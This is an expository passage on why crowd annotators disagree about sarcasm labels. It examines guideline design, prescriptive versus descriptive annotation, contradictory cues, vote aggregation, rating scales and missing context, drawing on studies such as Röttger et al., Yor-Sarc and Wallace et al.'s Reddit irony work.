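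Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, developed a way to find such differences in the labels themselves. They had workers mark entities, such as people and places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets, then grouped workers whose answers followed similar patterns. They found subgroups with different but valid interpretations of the task. According to Schaekermann and colleagues, the result shows that disagreement can depend on how conservatively or liberally workers read the category definitions.

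Kairam and Heer also compared the subgroups with expert labels. No subgroup was centred on the experts' answers, and the differences were systematic. A project that scored workers by their distance from the experts could therefore penalise a whole group for consistently applying a reasonable interpretation. The study looked at entity labelling, not sarcasm, so it doesn't show how many such subgroups exist among sarcasm annotators.

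One sentence in the instructions, such as "a remark can be sarcastic even if it mocks nobody", may settle a disagreement about what sarcasm means. A threshold for how clear the sarcasm must be is harder to put into words. If annotators are told to say yes only when the sarcasm is "clear", each must still decide what is clear, so examples of remarks just above and just below the threshold are likely to be more useful.

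### Undecided boundaries and missing instructions

Annotators may lack a rule because nobody gave it to them or because nobody has made one. In *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) give the example of the question "Is there a dog in this image?" A worker may wonder whether to count a wolf, a wax model or a partly visible dog. The answer depends on what the images are for. Someone training a self-driving car might care only about animals the car must avoid, while an online shop might want to include toy dogs.

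If the shop has already decided to include toys but forgot to say so, it can solve the problem by adding a line to the instructions. If it has never thought about toys, it has to make a decision first. Pradhan and colleagues point out that this dependence on the shop's decision also separates an ambiguous item from a difficult one. A good enough expert can identify a rare breed of dog, but a zoologist would still need to be told whether the shop wants toys.

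What counts as sarcastic is often left undecided, sometimes on purpose. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), five to seven crowd workers judged whether each reply in 10,003 exchanges from online debates was sarcastic. The researchers gave no definition and relied on the workers' intuitions, because earlier work had found that non-specialists tend to call all forms of verbal irony sarcastic.

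This is a good reason if the aim is to record how ordinary people use the word, but a weaker reason for expecting them to agree. A tendency has exceptions, and anyone who still wants a target will reject some replies that the others accept. Filatova, who built the collection of reviews used in the main experiment, gave a more general reason for expecting disagreement, calling the task inherently subjective because sarcasm has no formal definition. But a project can write its own definition, just as a shop can decide whether toys count as dogs in images even though no formal definition covers them.

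Written definitions of sarcasm can differ as much as annotators' private ones. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) gave workers several definitions, including one under which a sarcastic remark means the opposite of what it seems to say. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a competition entry that used a language model to predict how annotators would rate sarcasm, includes a narrower definition, under which the remark must also serve to hurt or humorously criticise.

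The fridge tweet is sarcastic under the broader definition, because its author means that this is no way to diet. It isn't sarcastic under the narrower one, because it criticises nobody, except perhaps the author. Two annotators will therefore disagree if they receive different definitions and agree if they receive the same one. Xu and Jurgens note more generally that a text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another.

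Giving workers several definitions at once, as the 2018 study did, would not resolve this dispute, since each annotator could find a definition to support their answer. Using several definitions did less harm in that study because the workers already knew the replies were sarcastic and had to pick out the sentences that provoked them.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

The fridge tweet doesn't settle which definition to use, so someone has to choose one or ask annotators to use their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a given rule whether or not they agree with it, while in descriptive annotation they give their own view, as they would in a survey. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its hate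 speech policy should use prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful should use descriptive annotation.

When annotators are supposed to apply a rule, a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the rule is inadequate, and either problem needs fixing. If they are supposed to give their own opinions instead, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find, so a low kappa can't be used to judge how well they did their job.

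Röttger and colleagues think most projects have chosen neither approach, so their data neither represent people's opinions nor consistently follow one rule. The sarcasm task in the main experiment was somewhat similar, because workers had no rule to apply, yet the researchers offered them a bonus for reaching the correct expert answer.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers took the tweets from an older collection, choosing only ones on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The majority had chosen "hateful" for half of the tweets and "not hateful" for the other half.

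| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Same as control | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, rose from 0.20 to 0.78 with detailed guidelines on tweets that people had already disagreed about. Many of these disagreements evidently arose because annotators lacked a shared rule, and could disappear once they had one.

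The control group received a definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. Its members agreed no more than the group giving personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that workers with little guidance fall back on their own views. To apply the definition, workers had to decide what is abusive, and people differ on that too. A one-line definition of sarcasm might fail to raise agreement for the same reason, even though workers in the main experiment complained of having no instructions.

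The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the detailed guidelines, because the published prompt for the prescriptive group also asked workers to set aside their personal feelings about each post, and the control group's prompt did not. That request probably had less effect than the guidelines. The experiment also involved hate speech, and guidelines may not have as large an effect on sarcasm labelling.

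The higher kappa also shows only that people followed the rule, not that the rule was right. The agreement rates and kappas imply that each group applied the label "hateful" about a fifth of the time or slightly less. Earlier annotators had labelled half of the same tweets hateful by majority vote, so the prescriptive group must have contradicted about a third of the old labels or more. Its members agreed with one another far more than the earlier annotators had, but that can't establish whose labels were better. To judge that, someone would have to read both sets of rules and decide which one defines hate speech the way the project needs.

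### Can guidelines take the credit for agreement in Yor-Sarc?

Annotators of a recent sarcasm dataset reached almost the same kappa as the prescriptive group. For *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) collected 436 short texts in Yorùbá, a West African language. About two thirds came from BBC News Yorùbá, and most of the rest from social media. Three native speakers separately labelled every text, calling it sarcastic if it conveyed a meaning contrary to the literal one. The team had refined the labelling guidelines through a pilot with 20 examples and the discussion that followed.

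All three annotators agreed on 363 texts, or 83%. If they had labelled at random, each at their usual rate, all three would have agreed on about 28%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77.

It is unclear how much the guidelines improved agreement on the Yorùbá texts, because no group labelled the texts without them. Jimoh and colleagues take the high share of unanimous labels as a sign that the guidelines were effective, and point out that several English studies reached lower kappas. Those studies used different texts and different annotators, and either could explain the difference. Jimoh and colleagues also attribute some of the agreement to the Yorùbá annotators' linguistic expertise. The annotators labelled around 40% of the texts sarcastic, which makes a high kappa easier to reach than when sarcasm is rare.

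A second group of similar speakers could label the same 436 texts given only the question "Is this sarcastic?" If their kappa were also close to 0.77, the guidelines would account for little of the agreement. A third group could label the texts using the finished guidelines, without any discussion. They might agree less than the original annotators, who may have learned one another's habits if they took part in the pilot discussions. The guidelines plausibly helped, but without such comparisons nobody can say by how much.

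The remaining disputes seem to come from different thresholds for calling a text sarcastic. One annotator labelled 46% of the texts sarcastic, another 41% and the third only 31%. Discussions afterwards showed that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence. The totals support this explanation. The most lenient and the strictest annotator disagreed about 69 texts, and their totals imply that the lenient one labelled 67 of those sarcastic and the strict one only two. (The paper instead reports a division of 42 to 27, which is incompatible with its own totals.) So the guidelines may have given the annotators a shared idea of sarcasm but left each of them to decide how much evidence was enough.

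*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* compared a language model's predictions with and without a definition of irony or sarcasm in its instructions. The model predicted how people would rate the sarcasm of a reply on a scale from 1 to 6. Removing the definition had mixed effects on the predictions. This is weak evidence about whether a definition helps people agree, because the human ratings already existed. The definition could improve the predictions only if it described what the annotators had been thinking.

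### Building guidelines from disputed items

Annotators' disagreements can reveal cases that the guideline writers did not think of, and professional annotation teams have long used disagreements for this purpose. Pradhan and colleagues describe the procedure of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. Trusted annotators label a sample, discuss the borderline cases and disagreements, agree on how to treat them, and update the guidelines before starting the next sample. The process gives good results, but it is slow and depends on people staying with the project.

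A cheaper variant by Bragg and Weld (2018), which Pradhan and colleagues also describe, first picks out the items workers disagree on most. If the guidelines already cover an item, it becomes a difficult example for training new workers. If they don't, the guidelines need another rule. Sorting items this way is useful because adding rules won't help annotators who overlooked the ones they had.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, went further and waited until after the labelling to set the rule. They argue that complete guidelines often take too much work to write, even for seemingly simple concepts. Screening out poor workers doesn't help when the instructions are ambiguous, because it can lead a project to reject honest work.

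In Revolt, workers label the items, explain the labels on which they disagree, and then review one another's explanations. This produces groups of related cases, and the person who requested the labels can decide afterwards where each group belongs. With sarcasm, for example, one group might contain jokes that people make at their own expense. The requester could include or exclude the whole group, and could change that decision later without asking the workers again.

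After collecting explanations from workers, the project must decide what each category includes. According to Pradhan and colleagues, Chang and colleagues tested their method on images and found that asking for explanations alone did not make labels more accurate. If a worker explains that wolves aren't dogs, others learn how that worker defines the category, but the project still hasn't decided whether to label wolves as dogs.

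Pradhan and colleagues used a three-stage process that looks for disputed cases before the labelling starts. First, workers read the draft instructions, search the internet for images whose labels the instructions don't settle, and give each image a short tag that names the problem. Next, the person in charge decides how to label one or more of these images. Finally, workers label the real data with those decisions added to the instructions. If the labels are still poor, the first two stages can be repeated.

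In experiments with six image-labelling tasks, the clarified instructions improved accuracy. Workers also did better when they saw important ambiguous examples than when they saw random ones. A picture of an ordinary spaniel, for example, doesn't help a worker decide whether to label a wolf as a dog. Experts provided the gold labels for these tasks, so higher accuracy means that workers agreed more often with the experts about what belonged in each category.

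Adapting this to sarcasm would be simple in principle. Workers could search for remarks like the fridge tweet and tag them "no target" or "laughing at oneself". But while one labelled example can show how images of wolves and toy dogs differ, a sarcastic remark may be unclear in several ways at once. A worker who sees it labelled "not sarcastic" might conclude that self-mockery doesn't count, or that the joke was too mild. Including the reason for the label would help prevent this.

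Guidelines built from disputes change over time, and Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators also interpret guidelines differently as their work progresses. If a project adds a rule about self-mockery after labelling 2,000 reviews, it needs to recheck them, or the dataset will contain labels based on two definitions.

Most projects also don't record which rule an annotator used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each item's label, as an earlier dataset on antisemitism did. Suppose one annotator labels a review not sarcastic under a rule that excludes friendly teasing, and another labels it sarcastic under a rule that includes mock praise. The record then shows that the two rules conflict or need an order of priority. If both annotators cite the rule on mock praise and still disagree, the cause is more likely to be how they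 read the review or how much evidence they require.

### What written rules leave open

Annotators also have to interpret the rules. The narrower definition of sarcasm seemed to exclude the fridge tweet because it criticised nobody else, but its author was making fun of the habit of staring at food without eating any. An annotator could reasonably say that the definition includes this as humorous self-criticism. Adding a sentence to the definition could settle whether the writer can be the target, but someone may then ask about jokes in which the writer mocks "people like us".

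Guidelines for hate speech have the same weakness. Röttger and colleagues mention a dataset whose 11 detailed criteria include the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and another whose definition depends on what the annotator thinks the writer intended. They add that even extensive legal definitions leave some room for interpretation. In such cases the number of rules is a poor guide to how much freedom annotators have, because one vague word can let them apply their own boundaries.

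Guidelines also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only come close to giving a clear answer for every possible item. Longer guidelines cover more cases but give annotators more to learn and look up. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of content guidelines, according to material a whistleblower shared in 2021. Few crowd workers will read that much before labelling a product review. A project that needs long guidelines also needs trained annotators and enough time for each item.

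Rules may also fail to correct a bias that annotators don't know they have. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues in which specially written prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not reliably eliminate it. The remaining disagreements may then be blamed on gaps in the rules when the cause lies with the annotators.

A rule that every annotator follows can still exclude a reasonable interpretation. If a project requires sarcasm to criticise an addressee and counts only the first of Leggitt and Gibbs's categories, its annotators could unanimously reject 453 tweets whose writers called them sarcastic. That may be acceptable for a project looking for hostile comments, but it would be a serious loss for one studying what people mean by sarcasm, and no disagreement would appear in the data to reveal it. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of a rule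 can disregard minority views, particularly if the people concerned have no part in making it. They also see an advantage in writing the rule down, because outsiders can then examine it and object.

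## Contradictory evidence within the text

Annotators who agree on what sarcasm is can still disagree about a review that shows signs of both mockery and sincere praise. Here is an invented review of a kettle: "Great kettle!!! Boils in just under twenty minutes, so I always have time for a shower. Looks lovely on the counter."

| Words | Evidence for "sarcastic" | Evidence for "not sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|
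| "Great kettle!!!" | Three exclamation marks may be mock enthusiasm | Many sincere reviews start like this |
| "just under twenty minutes" | This is very slow, yet "just under" usually introduces a good result | It may be a plain fact, or a slip for "two minutes" |
| "so I always have time for a shower" | Nobody buys a kettle for this reason | A good-humoured owner may really use the time this way |
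| "Looks lovely on the counter" | It may imply that the kettle is good only for display | It is specific praise, unrelated to the fault |

One annotator may skim past the number and notice only the praise. Two others may notice everything but disagree about whether the joke about the shower outweighs the compliment at the end. Yes-or-no answers don't show how close their judgments were. Annotators who are 45% and 55% sure that the review is sarcastic have almost the same impression but give opposite answers, while those who are 55% and 99% sure give the same answer.

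Readers can also interpret the same cue in opposite ways. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) asked small groups to interpret social media posts. One post thanked FedEx in capital letters for delivering a record player and included a row of identical emojis. One participant thought the repeated emojis showed strong feeling, while another wrote, "I'd use that many emojis mostly if I were being sarcastic lol".

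Such cues still help on balance. In an experiment by Kumar and Jaidka, 513 people tried to identify the emotion that each post's author had chosen to describe it. They got 1.32 more literal posts right out of eight, and 0.92 more sarcastic ones, when emojis, capitals and similar cues were left in than when they were removed. A regression in the same paper suggests that the cues reduced accuracy on sarcastic posts, but its estimate for those posts without cues is very imprecise.

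Some sarcasm looks sincere. For *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted sarcastic lines from television shows into seven types. They had the most trouble labelling deadpan, polite and brooding sarcasm consistently, even with definitions and examples of every type.

### Overlooked cues, mixed texts and double readings

If an annotator misreads "twenty minutes" as "two minutes", someone else can probably settle the dispute by pointing to the number. Annotators can also overlook a possibility that the text leaves open. Workers in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) judged what follows from sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "she began the book", where she could be reading or writing it. They disagreed because other scenarios were hard to imagine. Usually only one label was correct, so keeping both would have kept a wrong one.

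A different dispute arises if the kettle's owner is mocking the boiling time but sincerely likes the design. Two annotators may agree about every sentence and still disagree about the review, because one label has to cover all of it. Labelling each sentence separately would settle this, though annotators would still need to see the whole review, since "Great kettle!!!" is ordinary praise on its own. A project that needs one label per review can instead adopt a rule for mixed cases. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, for example, asked workers whether "any part" of a reply was sarcastic. Under that rule, one mocking sentence is enough to make the kettle review sarcastic.

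Neither approach helps when the same words support two complete readings. The owner of the slow kettle may be fond of it and amused by it, or may regret buying it and mock it throughout. An annotator can notice every cue and still find both readings reasonable. Outside information about the writer might show which reading was meant, unless the writer meant both.

People sometimes write ambiguously on purpose. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* that ambiguity lets writers send covert messages, to be polite or to mislead people while avoiding accountability. If the kettle was a present from a friend, its owner might want the friend to read praise and other buyers to read a warning. Neither label would then be wrong, but each would capture only one of the writer's two intended messages.

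In the main experiment, groups that gave contradictory evidence as the reason for their disagreement were less likely to reach agreement. Workers could choose that reason when someone had overlooked a cue, when the text was mixed, or when it could be read in two ways, so the result doesn't show which of these made agreement less likely.

### Collecting more votes

An obvious response to a divided vote is to ask more people. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* tested this on replies from online debates. The first round collected five to seven votes on each of 10,003 replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for sarcasm, compared with 0.68 for judging whether a reply expressed disagreement.

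For the second round, they chose 600 of these replies and collected 25 new judgements of each. An algorithm that weights votes by each worker's apparent reliability had picked out 100 replies as clearly sarcastic, 100 as clearly not sarcastic and 400 as uncertain. Workers could answer only yes or no, and were told to use their best judgement if they couldn't tell.

Alpha was higher this time, at 0.387, but the increase doesn't show that adding annotators produces agreement. Alpha measures how far pairs of annotators agree, so a larger panel makes the estimate more precise without raising it. The two figures also come from different selections of replies.

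What happened to individual replies is more informative.

| Reply | First round: "sarcastic" | Second round: "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|
| With gun bans, "sick things like this would never happen!" | 2 of 5 | 25 of 25 |
| Should atheists then define the vocabulary of Christianity? | 3 of 6 | 12 of 25 |
| "And this is a bad thing?" | 0 of 6 | 13 of 25 |

The reply about gun bans was a comment on a news story in which a student had killed a suspected burglar with a samurai sword. Anyone who forgot that the weapon was a sword could take the comment as a serious argument for gun control. All 25 later workers recognised the sarcasm, so the extra votes corrected a misleading early result. For the reply about Christianity, the extra votes only confirmed that readers were evenly divided.

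One post complained that activists wanted to make homosexuality seem normal, and a reply asked, "And this is a bad thing?" The algorithm had classed the reply as clearly not sarcastic. If half of all readers hear sarcasm in a remark, there is a 1 in 64 chance that six random readers will all miss it. That is unlikely for any one reply but will happen repeatedly among 10,003. The researchers suggest that the writer may have made the reply ambiguous on purpose, but the votes would also fit if workers, without a definition, disagreed about whether rhetorical questions like this one count as sarcasm.

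For the 400 uncertain replies, three votes predicted the final label about 80% of the time, and ten votes about 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that labels settle after about seven to ten votes. After 25 votes, only about nine of the 600 replies were still unclear.

However, "unclear" had a narrow meaning here. The researchers combined the votes in four ways, by simple majority and by three methods that take workers' reliability into account, and called a reply unclear if the methods didn't agree on a winner. A reply with 15 votes for "sarcastic" and 10 against would normally count as clear, so many more than the nine unclear replies could have divided the workers.

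### A stable majority without agreement

Suppose that 60% of all readers would call a remark sarcastic. A larger panel is more likely to reach that verdict by majority, but its size doesn't change how likely two randomly chosen readers are to agree.

| Readers on the panel | Majority says "sarcastic" | Two random readers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 52% |
| 7 | 71% | 52% |
| 25 | 85% | 52% |
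| 101 | 98% | 52% |

If 60% of readers call a remark sarcastic, two readers chosen at random will agree about it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 = 36% both say yes, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% both say no). If half the remarks in a dataset divided readers 60 to 40 and the other half 40 to 60, alpha would be about 0.04, barely above chance. Adding readers would not raise alpha, but a big enough panel would still give every remark a stable majority label.

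Extra votes are useful when the first few came from careless workers or happened to be unrepresentative. Careless or unskilled work was probably common in the debate study, where most workers gave the expected answer to only about two thirds of the clear replies. A majority vote can also be a better guide to what a writer meant than one reader's judgement, even if readers remain divided. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* compared readers' judgements with writers' own labels in English and Arabic. Individual readers roughly matched the best trained models or did slightly worse, but majority votes beat the models on every task.

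### Persistent splits in inference judgements

The best evidence that some disagreements persist however many annotators vote comes from natural language inference. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to rate on a slider how likely one sentence was to be true, given another. The final dataset had 496 sentence pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

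If people were making random errors around one answer, their ratings should form a single cluster. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with one bell curve and then with a mixture that could contain several. They checked both fits against ten ratings they had set aside, which a second cluster that arose by chance should predict badly. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and few had a third. For example, raters split into two clusters over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

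Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for the causes of such splits in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, and one of their examples is much like the kettle review. A speaker complains that a place, probably a stadium, is "not large enough", although about forty thousand people had squeezed into it. Three of five annotators said it follows that the place doesn't hold many people, which fits the complaint. The other two said the sentence contradicts this, which fits the number.

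The researchers examined 450 pairs on which exactly three of five annotators had originally agreed. Another team had since collected 100 votes on each pair. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label for only 18% of the pairs that depended on the meaning of a word, and for 13% of those that required a guess about what was likely. Most of these pairs therefore remained disputed. The percentages would be higher for ordinary pairs, since the researchers had started with disputed ones.

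Jiang and de Marneffe also argue that the same split in votes can arise in two ways. In one example, somebody calls something absurd and Sir James nods. When asked whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 annotators said yes and 35 said the text doesn't make this clear. Probably everyone understood the scene the same way but differed over how much a nod proves. With other sentences, people understand the words differently and may each be quite certain. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest using sliders, multiple answers or written explanations to tell the two cases apart, but they did not test this.

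Annotators can disagree about sarcasm for the same reasons. Some kettle reviews will leave every annotator slightly unsure, and others will divide annotators into two confident groups. But the 20% figure should not be applied to sarcasm, because it depends on which sentences the researchers chose, and because judging whether a sentence is true differs from judging whether its writer is joking.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that annotators disagree because a sentence can be read in two ways, but part of their method can't be used for sarcasm. They gave nine workers sentences that linguists had identified as ambiguous, such as "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car". Two workers said this contradicts the statement that the cat was not hit, and seven said it leaves the matter open. The researchers then replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", and all nine said the matter was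 open. With "I'm sorry to share" instead, all nine saw a contradiction. Over all the ambiguous examples, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the wording made the reading clear.

Workers who see the rewritten sentence about the cat still have to decide what it implies about the accident. Rewriting the kettle review as plain mockery would leave them nothing to decide, because choosing between the readings is the task in sarcasm detection. Kappa would be guaranteed to rise, but the increase would mean very little.

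Jayaweera and Dorr propose that systems detect ambiguous texts and classify the ambiguity before drawing any inference. They regard ambiguity in a text as independent of the annotation process, but acknowledge that no established method separates the disagreement it causes from disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or annotators' behaviour. Their proposal is untested. The remark "And this is a bad thing?" shows how hard the separation is, since the writer's wording and the missing definition could each explain why annotators disagreed. Somebody still has to read a disputed remark and judge whether it supports both labels.

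### Graded scales and an "ambiguous" option

On a graded scale, the annotators who are 45% and 55% sure about the kettle review can give neighbouring answers instead of opposite ones. The ratings can also show whether annotators cluster around the middle or split between the ends.

*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* used a six-point scale for sarcasm, from "not at all" to "completely". Agreement in its two rounds was 0.46 and 0.56 on Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank the items, with 1 for identical rankings. Nobody rated the same responses with a plain yes or no, so we can't tell from these figures whether the scale improved agreement. The scale also has no midpoint, so even an evenly divided reader has to lean one way. To train models, the researchers then counted "somewhat" and everything above it as sarcastic, which turned the adjacent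 ratings "not so much" and "somewhat" into opposite labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements, describes the dataset with its original six-point ratings, which preserve the difference between slight and strong disagreement.

A finer scale also gives people more to disagree about. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), annotators graded the relevance of search results on a four-level scale. Fleiss' kappa generally rose by about 0.10 when the researchers reduced the same judgements to yes or no. This comparison puts the four-level scale at a disadvantage, because Fleiss' kappa treats neighbouring grades as complete disagreement. However, people do use scales differently, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had to adjust for each rater's habits before comparing the ratings.

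Annotators can mark a text as ambiguous only if they notice its second reading, so an "ambiguous" option can miss double readings. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered* (Poesio and Artstein, 2005), 18 students marked what expressions in a dialogue about trains referred to. One speaker mentions a boxcar with a bad wheel and says that people will "start fixing that at midnight", where "that" could be the wheel or the boxcar. The students had instructions to mark every possible answer when an expression was ambiguous. In the first half of the dialogue, at least one student did so for 15 of 72 expressions. These 15 received 55 such marks, so on average fewer than four of the 18 students marked each one as ambiguous.

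Readers seem more willing to admit doubt about sarcastic posts than about literal ones. In the experiment by Kumar and Jaidka, participants could answer "Uncertain" instead of naming an emotion, and the odds that they did so were 2.69 times as high for sarcastic posts. "Uncertain" could mean that they saw two possible emotions or none, so a sarcasm project would do better to offer "both readings fit" and "I can't tell" as separate answers.

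Adding a middle option may also leave annotators disagreeing about when to use it. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), three annotators labelled Arabic tweets as for, against or neutral towards a topic. About 66% of the disagreements were between neutral and another label. This doesn't show that annotators seldom chose opposite labels, because two of the three possible pairs include neutral, and random disagreement would produce a similar figure if the labels were equally common. The same annotators agreed slightly less about whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral (0.485) than about whether they were sarcastic (0.526), a question that had no middle option.

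A project can also assign an "ambiguous" label itself, based on the annotators' votes. Jiang and de Marneffe did this with a label called "Complicated" and trained a model to predict it. The model confused "Complicated" with the ordinary labels more than it confused the ordinary labels with one another, probably because "Complicated" covered so many kinds of difficulty.

Showing annotators the possible readings may work better than leaving them to find ambiguity themselves. Liu and colleagues gave workers possible interpretations of each ambiguous sentence and asked which were plausible. On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted all the correct ones. For a sarcasm item that annotators disagree on, a project could describe the sincere and mocking readings and ask each annotator whether the one they didn't choose is also possible. Some would probably accept the other reading too readily, since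 the workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.

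## Missing context and the author's intention

One tweet in *iSarcasm* reads "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while". An annotator who pictures somebody celebrating a win will take it literally, while one who pictures a friend teasing somebody about a missed chance will read it as a joke. The tweet's author explained that a man had cashed out a sports bet for 5,000 when it would have gone on to win 295,000, so the author was deliberately playing down how much the man had missed out on.

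The tweet's words fit two situations, and each annotator labels it according to the one they assume. They disagree even though neither has overlooked a word and the tweet's cues don't contradict each other. People usually make such assumptions without noticing, so someone who never imagines the lost 295,000 will probably label the tweet with confidence. If both annotators make the same wrong assumption, the error doesn't show up as a disagreement in the data.

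### Kinds of context and who could supply them

| Kind of context | What it can reveal | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation thread | What the remark is answering | The project, if it saved the thread |
| Topic and setting | The linked article, the forum or the product | The project, or annotators who look it up |
| Author's history | Opinions the author has expressed elsewhere | The platform, while the posts are still public |
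| Shared events | What happened between the people involved | The author or someone who was there |
| Tone of voice and facial expression | Whether the delivery was mocking | A recording, if the remark was spoken |
| Intention and mood | What the author meant and felt | Only the author |

A thread is easy to save when its comment is collected, but it may be impossible to recover years later. *iSarcasm* set out to re-examine an earlier collection of 3,200 tweets but could retrieve only 1,832, because the others had disappeared from Twitter.

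An author can also signal sarcasm with a hashtag such as #sarcasm. In that earlier collection, the researchers removed such tags before annotators saw the tweets. Of the 831 retrieved tweets that had carried a tag, annotators labelled 486 (58%) not sarcastic. Some authors had probably added the tag because the words alone wouldn't convey the joke. Others may have been writing seriously about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

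Typed remarks have no tone of voice. Spoken ones do, but Caucci, Kreuz and Buder note in *What's a Little Sarcasm Between Friends* that researchers have found conflicting evidence about what sarcastic speech sounds like. Annotators can disagree even with video. Two annotators watched and labelled each scene in MUStARD, a collection of 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* reports that their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.23 for most of the scenes and 0.59 for the rest. Without labels made from the transcripts alone, these figures can't show how much the actors' voices helped. Many of the jokes also depend on earlier episodes, which a short clip leaves out.

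### What Reddit annotators did when they could ask for context

In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) gave annotators a button for requesting context and recorded when they used it. Three university students labelled 3,020 comments, containing 10,401 sentences, from six Reddit forums on politics, religion and technology, judging whether the author had meant each sentence ironically. The researchers gave them little guidance, partly to find out how far people agree without it. Pairs of students agreed on an average of 84% of the sentences, but they found most sentences unironic, so the average kappa was only 0.341.

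The students first saw only the comment. If they couldn't decide, they gave a provisional answer and could then ask for the discussion thread, the web page it was about or the author's earlier comments. They requested context for 30% of comments on average, but individual students' rates ranged from 12% to 56%, so two students labelling the same comment had often read different things. Letting annotators choose whether to see context can therefore create disagreements between those who looked and those who didn't.

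One commenter told Senator Ted Cruz that his marathon speech was a "Great idea" that had "made the republicans look like the sane ones". All three students asked for context. The comment came from a forum for conservatives, and Cruz is a conservative, which suggests the praise was sincere. But the commenter had repeatedly disparaged Cruz elsewhere, writing for instance that "Ted Cruz is no Ronald Reagan". After looking at the context, all three labelled the comment ironic. A student who had checked only the forum might have confidently labelled it sincere.

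Wallace and colleagues also published counts of each student's answers before and after seeing the context. They give the following totals.

| Student | Comments counted | Ironic before context | Ironic after context | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | 150 (42%) | 94 (27%) | 116 (33%) |
| Second | 822 | 242 (29%) | 203 (25%) | 141 (17%) |
| Third | 772 | 383 (50%) | 201 (26%) | 232 (30%) |
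| Total | 1,948 | 775 (40%) | 498 (26%) | 489 (25%) |

The students changed about a quarter of their answers, and 78% of the changes were from ironic to not ironic. They withdrew about half of their initial judgements of irony, but only 9% of their initial judgements that a comment was not ironic. On these comments, then, the lack of context mostly led them to suspect irony that they later decided wasn't there. (The counts don't quite match the reported rates. If every student labelled all 3,020 comments, 1,948 requests would be 22% and not 30%, so some requests are probably missing from the counts.)

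The students were also more confident after seeing the context, but neither their confidence nor their revised answers show that they agreed more with one another. If two of three students call a comment ironic and one of those two switches after reading the thread, the vote is still two to one. Wallace and colleagues did not report agreement before and after the students saw the context, so readers can't tell from the paper whether it rose.

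The table gives some evidence that context may have brought the students closer to agreement. Before seeing the context, the three students called between 29% and 50% of these comments ironic, and afterwards their rates were within two percentage points of one another. However, each student had asked about a different set of comments, and people who find irony equally often can still disagree about which comments are ironic.

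The odds that someone had asked for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student finally labelled ironic as for other comments. Wallace and colleagues conclude that words and punctuation are often not enough to recognise irony. Students may also have asked for context whenever they suspected irony, whether or not the thread then helped. But a simple program that classified comments by their words and punctuation also made more mistakes on comments for which students had requested context, so those comments were probably harder to judge from the text alone.

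### Why review workers rarely blamed missing context

Only 4% of the sarcasm workers in the main experiment blamed missing context, but this is weak evidence that product reviews seldom need it. The figure is a share of workers who chose a reason from a list, while the 30% for Reddit is a share of comments. The students also got extra information when they pressed the button, whereas review workers were explaining why people might disagree and got none for choosing "missing context".

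The list also encouraged a narrow idea of context, because its example for the sarcasm task was the identity of the product. A worker who could tell that a review was about a novel might not have thought of the reviewer's taste as missing context. Wallace and colleagues give the example of someone who usually reviews Dostoevsky and then writes a glowing review of *Twilight*. The review is probably ironic, but a reader who sees only this review has no reason to suspect irony, because plenty of people sincerely enjoy *Twilight*.

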